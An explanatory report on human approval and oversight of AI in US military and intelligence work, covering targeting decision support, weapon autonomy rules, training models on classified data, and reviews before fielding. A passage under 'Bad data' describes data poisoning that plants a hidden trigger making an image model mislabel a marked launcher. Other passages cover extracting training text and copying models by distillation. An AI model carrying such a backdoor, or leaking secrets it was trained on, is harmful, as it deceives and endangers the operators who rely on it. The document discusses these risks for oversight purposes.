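# AI in military and national-security decisions: where humans approve and what oversight is proposed

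## What the systems do and where a person approves

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces and intelligence agencies use for work that used to need trained people, such as reading intercepted messages, finding vehicles in satellite images, planning operations, defending computer networks and guiding weapons. The United States has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, but the scale of military AI is newer, as is the use of general-purpose models much like those companies sell to the public. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) is building more than 300 projects that use AI, according to an October 2026 congressional audit reported in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

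Governments that adopt AI for military and national-security decisions usually promise that a person will approve the important ones. The value of that promise depends on what the software produces and when in a long process the person gives approval.

### Five kinds of output

It helps to sort the uses by what the output leads to, because the same language model can sit behind several of them.

An intelligence report informs a reader. If the model has mistranslated an intercepted call, the reader may believe something false, but there may be time to notice the mistake. A ranked list of targets is closer to harm because each entry is something a force might destroy. An operational plan assigns aircraft, munitions and times to those targets. In a cyber action, the software itself acts on a computer, for example by breaking into it or cutting it off from a network, and it may work faster than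 anyone could approve each step. In a weapon engagement, the weapon fires at a target or flies into it.

Decision support systems produce reports, lists and plans, which have no effect until a person acts on them. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes these systems as tools that turn large volumes of data into recommendations for people across the chain of command. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from different sources and supports targeting. The deputy defence secretary made it a formal programme in March 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven reportedly incorporates Claude, a commercial model from Anthropic.

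### Classes of weapon, and the loop

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's latest revision of Directive 3000.09, distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapon systems. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track potential targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target in the final phase, provided the operator keeps the choice of what to hit.

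The classification therefore depends on what counts as choosing a target. The directive's glossary counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group", but not a model of tank. A drone is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon when an operator sends it against those four tanks at the crossroads, but an autonomous one when it is sent to hit any tank of that model in the valley. In practice, the boundary quickly blurs. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the law and policy journal Just Security, gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one, or whether the operator's choice stopped applying when the formation broke up.

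Academic writers and journalists more often describe human control in terms of a decision loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody intervenes after activation. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The match is rough because the directive also counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, even though a person can stop them.

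Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small drone that carries its own warhead, had a human in the loop. The operator flew the drone to the target and gave up control only for the final dive. A human is on the loop when a defensive system shoots down a salvo of incoming missiles by itself but an operator can stop it. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, is an example of a system with a human out of the loop. Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

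The same hardware can have a human in the loop or on the loop, depending on software settings and standing orders, so an outsider could not tell which by looking at it. The company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview its chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each potential target, which puts the human in the loop.

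### One strike, seven approvals

In an invented case, a surveillance drone films a truck with a long tube on its back, parked in a clearing. An image model labels it a missile launcher, with a confidence of 0.91. Other software combines the video with a satellite picture and an intercepted radio message, ranks the truck second on a list of targets, and estimates the harm a strike would do to nearby civilians. An analyst selects the truck and requests options for striking it. The software lists two: an aircraft with a small guided bomb, twenty-five minutes away, and an armed drone already overhead with a larger munition. Then the truck's crew starts packing up. The commander consults a legal adviser and orders the armed drone to fire. The munition guides itself onto the truck, and another drone films the wreck.

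People could have approved, or refused, at seven points:

1. Use of the data. Long before the strike, an official allowed a developer to train the image model on a stock of military video. If that stock contained few timber lorries, the model may well mistake one for a launcher.
2. Release of the model. Somebody decided that this version was good enough to leave the laboratory. Every update raises the same question again, or ought to.
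3. Fielding of the system. An official accepted the model, the screens, the data links and the training of the operators as one working whole. US policy adds a review by three senior officials for many autonomous weapons, but neither the software nor the self-guiding munition in this case would need it.
4. The target. The analyst nominates the truck, and somebody with authority accepts that it is a launcher and that the law of war allows an attack on it.
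5. The weapon. This is a separate judgment, because a target can be lawful while the only munition available is too large for the place where it stands.
6. The order to fire. It is the last point at which a refusal prevents anything.
7. The review afterwards. Investigators compare the wreck with the label and decide whether the system stays in use. They cannot undo the strike, though they may prevent the next mistake.

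Public argument about the human in the loop is mostly about the order to fire, but by then earlier steps have settled much of what the commander can see. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways write, these systems structure the decision space before the human enters it. The commander weighs the truck against the other targets near the top of the list, and doesn't consider those the software ranked fortieth or never flagged.

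Armed forces also want fewer people in this chain. CSIS counts three to six people for a typical strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine, including a pilot, an operator watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. It concludes that software is the only way to reduce that number. With hundreds of thousands of drones a month, a military has a clear reason to want fewer people per strike, and approving strikes is part of what those people do.

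### What an approval needs

Formal approval changes what happens only if the person giving it has the authority to refuse, information that does not come from the machine, and enough time to use that information. Someone also has to record who decided.

The commander in the launcher case plainly has the authority to refuse. The analyst may not, if the job is to pass nominations upward at a set rate. Pressure from above can also remove that authority without changing the procedure. An article on AI-assisted strikes in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, was written by an officer who claims to have "been in the room". It ends by reminding readers that they can say no, which suggests the officer thought some of them needed the reminder.

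Independent information is probably the hardest of the four to get. The truck is on the list because of a video, a satellite picture and a radio intercept. If one piece of software interpreted all three and the commander sees only its conclusions, their apparent agreement could come from a single fault in that software. The confidence score of 0.91 isn't independent either, because the model produced it. An analyst who watches the raw video without having seen the label could provide an independent check, as could a report from someone on the ground. The first question in a checklist that The Cove proposes for military lawyers is whether the target is lawful on the evidence held independently of the AI. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a July 2026 bill in Congress that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets against a non-AI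 source for five years.

People often have little time to check a system's recommendation. The Cove's article describes a hypothetical commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike and a legal officer who has thirty of those seconds to advise. Real figures are hard to establish. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a targeting system called Lavender was used in Gaza and that operators spent about twenty seconds on a recommendation. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and called the figures baseless. Whether the time is enough depends on what is being checked. Twenty seconds is enough to confirm a map reference but not to find out who is in a house, and a person in a hurry is more likely to accept what the screen shows (automation bias).

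Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, and to keep logs that a human can read. For the launcher, a useful log would record the model version, what the commander's screen showed, and who approved the target, the weapon and the shot. Without it, a later review would have little evidence, and everyone who signed off earlier could blame someone else. Monitoring after deployment is not guaranteed. KJZZ reported that the congressional auditors surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, and officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

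### Human judgment and human control

The Pentagon's directive requires that weapons be designed to leave the people who command and operate them room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It does not require a human in the loop before a weapon can kill, though many people believe US policy does. The Congressional Research Service explains that the standard calls for broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander can make many of those decisions before launch. The directive also requires clear procedures for switching a system's functions on and off, but it bans no class of weapon. When the Pentagon published the current version in 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system",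 Breaking Defense reported.

Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, and Just Security knew of no reports that it had deployed fully autonomous offensive ones.

The rival standard is "meaningful human control". More than 70 states backed that phrase, or similar wording, as a binding rule at treaty talks in March 2026, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point. The American delegation rejected the word "control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". It argues that no single threshold fits every weapon, because a system defending against drones in a high-threat area may need less human input in the moment than a munition circling over a city. It also argues that the law of war already requires human judgment in telling soldiers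 from civilians and in weighing harm to civilians against military gain.

The two standards could give different answers in the launcher example. Suppose the commander has no operator to spare, so she sends a munition to circle over the valley for an hour and attack any launcher of that model. She has considered the place, the hour, the type of target and the chance of civilians being there. That could be enough under the American standard, provided the weapon had passed its senior review, but it probably would not meet a strict reading of meaningful human control, because nobody looked at the specific launcher being attacked.

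There is no agreed definition of "meaningful human control" or of "appropriate" judgment, a term the United States has deliberately left vague. The Cove notes that the British defence ministry uses both vocabularies, with "appropriate human oversight" in one document and "meaningful human control" in another. The vagueness suits some parties more than others, because it is hard to catch anyone breaking a standard that varies with circumstances. The Lieber Institute's article, which is somewhat sympathetic to the American case, concedes that even "appropriate" judgment can become a formality when machines generate targets in large numbers.

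The American directive covers weapon systems but excludes cyber capabilities and any software that is not part of a weapon. It therefore applies to the munition that hit the truck but not to the software that found and ranked the truck. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to extend the directive to decision support and have operators review each AI-generated target at every stage. CSIS, which wants the United States to move faster on autonomy, also argues for counting targeting software as a weapon. However, its proposed definition covers software that can select and engage targets without an operator, so on a literal reading it would exclude a system that waits for a commander's approval.

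Either change could have gone into the next version of the directive. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to have become public by early December.

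## Training models on national-security knowledge

In the launcher example, an official first had to let a developer train an image model on military video. Officials face the same decision with language models, but about a much wider range of secrets. A commercial model has learned mostly from public text, so it may describe missile launchers in general well but has no information about the one an agent photographed last week. An intelligence service that wants help with that photograph has to combine the model with its own files. It can do this in four ways, which differ mainly in where the secrets end up.

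### From the public model to the closed network

The simplest way to use a model with secret information is to install it unchanged on a closed network, one with no link to the public internet. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. Engineers copy that file onto computers in a government building or in a part of a commercial cloud that the government has accredited for secrets. US spy agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An analyst can then type in a secret question without the text leaving the network. Answering it doesn't change the weights, so the model retains nothing from the exchange. The system's logs may retain the text, so they need the same protection as any other secret file.

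At the Pentagon, this step requires two security approvals. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's network, gives the cloud service a provisional authorisation. An authorising official then accepts the remaining risk by signing an authority to operate. Both approvals appear in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a software instruction that took effect on 8 September. Neither approval shows that anyone has checked the model's answers about missile launchers.

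The Pentagon grades cloud services by "impact level". Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified data, level 6 covers secret data, and officials generally use level 7 for networks above that. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for levels 6 and 7 on 1 May 2026. Anthropic was not among them because of a dispute over contract terms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters that by September about 90 per cent of the classified work that had used Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that the Maven targeting system had switched months earlier.

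Retrieval adds a search step without changing the model. When the analyst asks about launchers near a certain town, software searches a store of classified files and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt. The model drafts its answer from those passages and, in a well-built system, cites them. The classified information stays in the files, where an official can correct or delete it. Whoever controls access to the files is responsible for approval. Under the ordinary rules for classified information, a reader must have both the right clearance and a need to know, and the search software has to apply the same test to the person asking. The Pentagon has a similar but unclassified system called GAMECHANGER, a search tool for its policy documents, which the Department of War (2026) moved to its general AI platform in June.

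Fine-tuning puts secrets into the model's weights. Engineers take a finished model and continue its training on, say, ten years of intelligence reports, so that it can handle the service's abbreviations and link a unit to its equipment without a search. At each word, the training program compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the weights to make that word more probable. If the model came to give every next word a probability of one, it could recite the reports. Engineers stop long before that, but some recitation is a normal by-product of the method. The facts end up spread across billions of weights, where no one can look up a particular secret or reliably delete it.

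It is uncertain whether American companies already train models on classified files. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where companies such as OpenAI and xAI could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of the model, after the Pentagon had tried the method on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Before this plan, models in classified settings had processed classified data but had not been trained on it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* relies on the MIT Technology Review report, so it adds no confirmation. The only public source for the plan still seems to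 be one unnamed official, and no public evidence shows that the training has begun.

Under the plan, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The plan leaves open who decides whether a given set of agent reports may go into a model, which will be an awkward question because many such reports belong to agencies outside the Pentagon. Fine-tuning must also be repeated for each new model. Michael told reporters that the leading supplier changes every month, maybe every week. A department that wants to keep switching will find retrieval much cheaper, because the same file store works with any new model.

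The remaining option is a purpose-built model, trained more or less from scratch for one job, such as finding vehicles in drone video. Its builders can list all the data used to train it, so an official who approves the data at least knows what the approval covers. But a vehicle detector cannot summarise an intercepted call, and few governments could pay for a general language model of their own. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to adapt commercial or open-source technology, and to customise it or build their own where security or mission needs rule out a commercial product. Open models fall between commercial and purpose-built ones, because a government that holds the weights can fine-tune them without company staff. Two of the seven companies in the May agreements, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, make open models, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms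 for AI on Classified Systems* (2026).

### GenAI.mil and the government versions

Pentagon staff mostly use these models through GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil and a government version of xAI's Grok, both cleared for impact level 5. The uses on offer are fairly routine. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* mentions disaster-response planning, market research for purchases and drafting transport requirements.

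The platform has grown quickly, but officials' figures need care. According to DefenseScoop (2026), Michael said in June that the number of AI users had risen from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million people "using AI every day". The department's later figure of 1.7 million counts everyone who has opened the platform since its launch, so daily use is probably well below what Michael described. The department also says users built hundreds of thousands of AI agents in the first six months, yet in September an official told Vincent that agents were impossible to build on the platform. They may mean different things by "agent", which can refer to a saved set of instructions for a chatbot or to much more complex software that carries out a task in many steps. The same official could do in twenty minutes at home, with a paid Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems.

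The government versions can differ from the public ones in more than where they are hosted. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes that became the basis of the tools now on its classified networks. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) gives this account, based on more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

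The request is understandable because public models decline some questions about weapons, and an officer's job may consist mostly of such questions. But training a model to refuse less could also make it less likely to say that the evidence is too thin. Testers would have to check for that separately.

In July 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department planned to deploy GenAI.mil's models at higher classification levels (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). At those levels, it becomes much harder to decide who may see which answer.

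### The clearance problem

A model trained on classified information could reveal it to users who aren't cleared to see it. For example, an agency might fine-tune a model on top-secret reports, some of which name an agent inside a foreign ministry, and then offer the model to staff who have only a secret clearance. If one of them asked who might know about the ministry's plans, the model could supply the name. Restricting access to the files wouldn't prevent this, because the user wouldn't need to open one. Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, warned of this kind of leak, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek account of the MIT Technology Review report.

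In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that a language model can reveal its training text. They prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, many times and recovered hundreds of passages word for word. The passages included names and telephone numbers, and some had appeared in only one training document. Developers have since trained their models not to recite training text, which makes recitation rarer but doesn't remove the text from the weights.

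An agency can keep a separate model on each network, so that a model trained on top-secret files stays on the top-secret network. This treats the weights as being as secret as the most secret document used to train them, which is surely the right starting point, but it doesn't prevent leaks within a network. People with a top-secret clearance aren't allowed to read everything marked top secret, because agencies divide the most sensitive material into compartments and admit people to each one separately. Ten compartments allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of access. No agency will train a thousand models, so it must either leave out the compartmented reports and lose much of the benefit, or accept that some users will get answers they aren't cleared to see. Emily Harding, a researcher at CSIS, calls this choice between too much data and too little a Catch-22, according to The News International's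 *Can AI protect classified data?*.

Separate models also cost more, and the agencies are short of advanced chips. The White House also wants more sharing, and in NSPM-11 it gave the Pentagon, the intelligence director, the energy department and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to start joint exchanges of AI data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves". An enclave is a closed network, or part of one, with its own security rules. Sharing makes sense when five agencies would otherwise each build the same translation tool, but a model that moves to a less secret enclave takes with it whatever it has learned. The memorandum's public text has no rule on who must approve such a move, though its classified annex may have one.

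Limiting retrieval by the user's clearance avoids much of this, provided the software checks the clearance before the model receives the document. If the agent's name is in neither the training data nor the prompt, the model can't repeat it. Brian Raymond, chief executive of the data company Unstructured, told The News International that this approach lets analysts retrieve only the data their job allows.

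The method depends on every file having the right label, but many files are mislabeled. In August 2026 the Air Force said that hundreds of officials were working with outdated tools, and it described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. When labels are wrong, searches leave out over-classified files that users need and return under-classified files that they shouldn't see.

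The Pentagon now wants AI to help with the labels as well. In early October Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered a small first deployment of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the single reference for the department's original classification decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Specially designated officials have historically made those decisions, which determine whether new information is secret and at what level. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thinks automation could reduce wrong labels but worries that mistakes could spread faster. If software writes the labels and a retrieval system relies on them to control access, a single label set too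 low opens the file to every user at that level, and perhaps to allies. An official who checks a sample of the results will catch a labelling rule that is wrong everywhere more easily than a wrong label on the one report in ten thousand that names an agent.

Even if ten documents are correctly labeled and each is harmless at the secret level, together they may reveal where a submarine is. Wallin raises this aggregation problem about declassified data, and it applies at least as strongly to a system built to gather scattered passages and draw a conclusion from them. A human reader might take weeks to find the ten documents, and that effort used to give some protection.

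Checks on the output come last, when software scans the answer and blocks anything above the user's clearance. They can catch a name or a code word but are much worse at recognising a secret in other words, such as "the deputy minister's driver". There is also a practical snag. A filter that recognises a top-secret name has to contain the name in some form, so it can't safely sit on the secret network it protects. Even a good filter lets things through at scale. If users ask a million questions a month, one answer in a thousand contains something above the user's clearance, and the filter blocks 99 per cent of those, ten leaks still get out every month. (The figures are invented, but the multiplication isn't forgiving with other ones either.)

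The most defensible approach is probably to fine-tune models only on material that every user of the network may read, provide the rest through retrieval, and use output checks as a secondary safeguard. This reduces performance somewhat, which commanders under time pressure may well resent.

### Bad data, old data and secret tests

An adversary who suspects that an intelligence service trains models on intercepted messages can send false ones for it to intercept. An analyst who doubts a report can set it aside, but fine-tuning blends the report with thousands of others, which makes it harder to set aside. Planted data can also create a hidden trigger. For example, an image model could work normally until it sees a launcher with a certain painted marking, which it then labels a lorry. A malware scan would not detect the trigger, because planting it slightly changes the model's weights without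 adding malicious code to the file.

Outdated intelligence is a less dramatic problem but probably a more common one. A model that learned in January where an air-defence battery stood may give the same position in June, with no sign that the information is old. Agencies also withdraw reports, for instance after discovering that a source invented them. An official can delete a withdrawn report from a retrieval system, and the next answer will leave it out. If a model was fine-tuned on the report, the agency has to either work out what the model absorbed from it, which is mostly impossible, or retrain from an earlier copy.

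Language models also state errors fluently and confidently. Fine-tuning on finished intelligence reports may make this worse, because the model learns to write like an experienced analyst whether or not it has the facts. Its public training text contains little about subjects such as secret weapons programmes, so it has the least information where readers will find its claims hardest to check.

Academics and rival companies constantly test public models and publish what goes wrong, so outsiders would normally find some of these faults. On a classified network, only people with clearances can see the test questions, answers or failures, and the company that made the model may also see little of them. The planned trial on commercial satellite images could produce results that outsiders can check, but good performance there would not show that the model reads agent reports correctly.

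In NSPM-11, the White House ordered two steps that might help. The first is a computing plan, due within 90 days, that includes an AI test range for national-security uses if Congress provides the money. The second is a set of standard methods for testing and verifying AI, which the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, and the intelligence director must submit within 120 days. Common methods would help agencies understand each other's test results, which matters if they are going to exchange models. But the methods are to be published only "where appropriate", and even if they are, outsiders would have to take the agency's word for any results kept secret.

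Another risk is that a model could be stolen. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum's concern with distillation, in which someone questions a model repeatedly and trains a copy on the answers. Copying a commercial model costs its maker money, but a copy of a model trained on agent reports could also contain some of the information in those reports.

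### Approval of code that AI has written

The Pentagon's September instruction has the most concrete approval rule at this stage, for software. Developers use AI to write and change code, including code in mission-critical systems. The instruction requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that matter for security or safety. For example, if a coding model rewrites the routine that keeps a drone inside its assigned area, a person has to accept the change before it goes in. The instruction treats all AI-generated code as "unverified input", subject to the same or similar review and security tests as human-written code, and developers remain accountable for the result.

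Developers may enter non-public information only into AI services that run on the department's own systems and have its approval. For proprietary software, the supplier must also guarantee by contract that it won't use government data or prompts to train any model outside the department, including public ones, and must let designated officials audit the service. These rules don't forbid the classified training that MIT Technology Review described, since a military version that stays inside the department is not an outside model.

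The instruction also requires teams to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, so an investigator could trace a fault to a particular model. Teams must set performance benchmarks for each AI capability, meet them before deployment and keep monitoring them afterwards. But software that the department funds as research or as an early prototype is exempt until it moves into acquisition or operational use, and any part of the department can apply for an exception. Each part of the department also designs its own review, so someone could approve four hundred AI-written changes in an afternoon and still comply on paper.

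### Signing an AI-drafted intelligence report

Intelligence analysts worked under written standards long before language models existed. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence revised in 2015, requires reports to describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, and analyse alternatives. It also defines terms of probability, so "likely" means a chance of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. A companion directive requires reports to cite their sources. These requirements apply to the finished report, whether a person or a model wrote the first draft.

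An analyst might have to judge whether a foreign armoured brigade will move to the border within a month. The software retrieves forty reports and drafts two pages concluding that a move is likely. Before signing, she opens the cited reports to see whether they support the draft's claims. She also checks for common origins, because reports from three agencies may all rely on the same colonel, and a draft can easily present them as independent. She runs her own search for reports that point the other way. She then replaces the draft's "likely" with her own estimate, since the model may have used the word simply because such reports often contain it, without any underlying probability such as 55 per cent. Finally, she marks the classification of each paragraph and passes the report to a reviewer, who checks the argument before the agency releases it.

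Reviewing also gets harder. A reviewer can ask an analyst who wrote her own report how she reached a judgment, and her answer usually shows whether she had good reasons. An analyst who accepted an AI draft may have little to add to it. Analysts will also face pressure to save time. If software can read forty reports in a minute and an analyst needs two days, her manager will eventually ask why her own report still takes two days. Some pressure to use AI already comes from above. One official told Vincent of refusing to look at any work that staff had not run through AI at least once.

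Readers may not learn whether AI helped produce a report. The Biden administration's October 2024 framework on AI in national security barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output without sufficiently warning the reader. President Trump rescinded the memorandum behind that framework, along with its associated guidance, in NSPM-11, which also ordered a new governance policy within 90 days. Unless that policy restores the warning requirement, any duty to disclose AI use rests on Directive 203's general requirement that reports describe their sources and methods. An agency could reasonably read that requirement as covering AI models, but it could also decide that an AI drafting tool, like a word processor, is not a method.

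As a simple precaution, the analyst could write down her own estimate, and the two or three reports it depends on, before she opens the draft. She can then investigate any disagreement between her estimate and the draft, and even if they agree, the reviewer has at least one judgment that didn't come from the software.

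## Review and testing before a system is fielded

A fault in a weapon or targeting program will recur wherever a force uses it. Armed forces therefore try to decide whether a system is fit for use before fielding it, in addition to having people check individual outputs such as AI-drafted reports. The most detailed public procedure for that decision is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, whose current text dates from January 2023.

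The munition sent to circle over the valley for an hour is an autonomous weapon system because nobody picks the particular launcher it attacks, so senior officials have to approve it twice.

### Two reviews, before development and before fielding

Three officials must approve the munition at each of two stages, before it enters formal development and before it goes into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the US military, take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

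Formal development begins at Milestone B in the largest programmes and after the preliminary design review in others, so engineers may have worked on the munition for years by then. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, and the Department of Defense included prototypes in that definition. A service therefore can't avoid the fielding review by labelling a munition experimental before sending it to war.

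A working group of policy officials, lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff supports the reviewers, who have to verify the following:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls and the training allow it |
| Time and place | The design keeps attacks within the commander's limits, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate item |
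| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design reduces the chance and the consequences | Safeguards work, and someone monitors changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests cover realistic conditions and show that engineers can correct the software fast enough |
| Operators | No separate item | They have training, readable controls and a clear way to switch functions off |
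| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the department's principles | Use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

The blanks in the right-hand column are a little surprising. They mean that reviewers have no separate duty before fielding to confirm that the munition will not attack the valley's farm lorries, or that it stops after the hour. They have to rely on the test results for that, since the directive elsewhere requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon stays within its limits. The legal review won't settle it, because lawyers at this stage ask whether the weapon is lawful to acquire and use, and the commander still has to judge each attack.

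The directive sets no threshold for passing review or testing. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, which leaves reviewers to decide what is acceptable.

Statistics also limit what testers can learn. If the munition makes no wrong attack in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a thousand takes roughly 3,000 error-free trials. Nobody will fire that many munitions in testing, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation, which includes only the lorries and launchers that its designers thought to add. The directive does require realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, which helps if the testers are as inventive as the enemy.

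Software updates complicate the procedure. A modified weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The reviewers also want proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. Fast corrections are useful, but each one raises the question of whether the three senior officials' approval still applies.

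### Exemptions and waivers

Four classes of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a jammer

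Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that the department's purchasing rules require a written record of why a weapon is exempt. Commanders may not use an exempt weapon outside its class without new approval.

The exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon, which can be a weak basis for classification when software can change how the weapon works. Just Security gives the example of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. Its manufacturer says a human operator carries out its strikes, but a 2021 United Nations report described it hunting convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to its operator. The manufacturer disputes that the drone was autonomous there. An American version would need two senior reviews if it were classified as autonomous, but none if the manufacturer's account were accepted.

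The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for any weapon in cases of urgent military need, if one of the reviewing officials requests a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set a time limit on the waiver.

### Changes since 2012

The Pentagon issued the original directive in November 2012. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted it. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), an annotated reading of the 2023 text for the Center for a New American Security, he called that text the first major update since 2012. The 2012 version already included the double review. The 2023 version replaced the chairman of the Joint Chiefs with the vice chairman and reflected a reorganisation that had split one under secretary's job in two. It also added the exemption for defending drones. The 2012 waiver clause said a waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023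 clause omits this, although a separate paragraph still requires each service to carry out a legal review.

The Defense Department's revised policy on autonomous weapons grew from 15 to 24 pages, adding ethics principles, a working group and a flowchart officials can use to determine whether their weapon needs review. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023), experts saw these additions as help in getting through the review process and found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision had not radically changed the policy, and criticized it for that.

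It is hard to tell how often anyone has used the procedure. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual systems. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the reviews took place in secret. Programme managers may also have designed their weapons to stay in an exempt class, in which case the requirement influenced the designs even though no review took place. Public information does not show which of these explanations is correct.

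### The software outside the directive

None of this applies to cyber tools or to the program that ranked the truck, because both fall outside the directive. The earlier version's scope statement, as reproduced by the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, also excluded cyber systems but did not mention non-weapon systems. The Pentagon therefore added the explicit exclusion of non-weapon systems just as targeting software was becoming more important. Michael Horowitz, then in charge of the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need at the time to add them to the directive.

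Targeting software does face other checks, including security approvals for its network and the ordinary tests that come with a purchase. But it is odd that this directive requires two reviews by senior officials for a munition that can destroy one launcher and none for a program that ranks targets across a whole theatre of war.

CSIS proposes closing the gap by treating the chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. The directive defines autonomy by what a system does, so software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides what to strike could meet that definition whatever hardware carries out the attack. CSIS argues that it soon will, and points to Ukraine, where the army already depends on shared software called Delta to coordinate about 400 types of drone. CSIS wants the definition to cover "any agent" that can select and engage targets, whether it runs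 in a munition or in the software that commands one.

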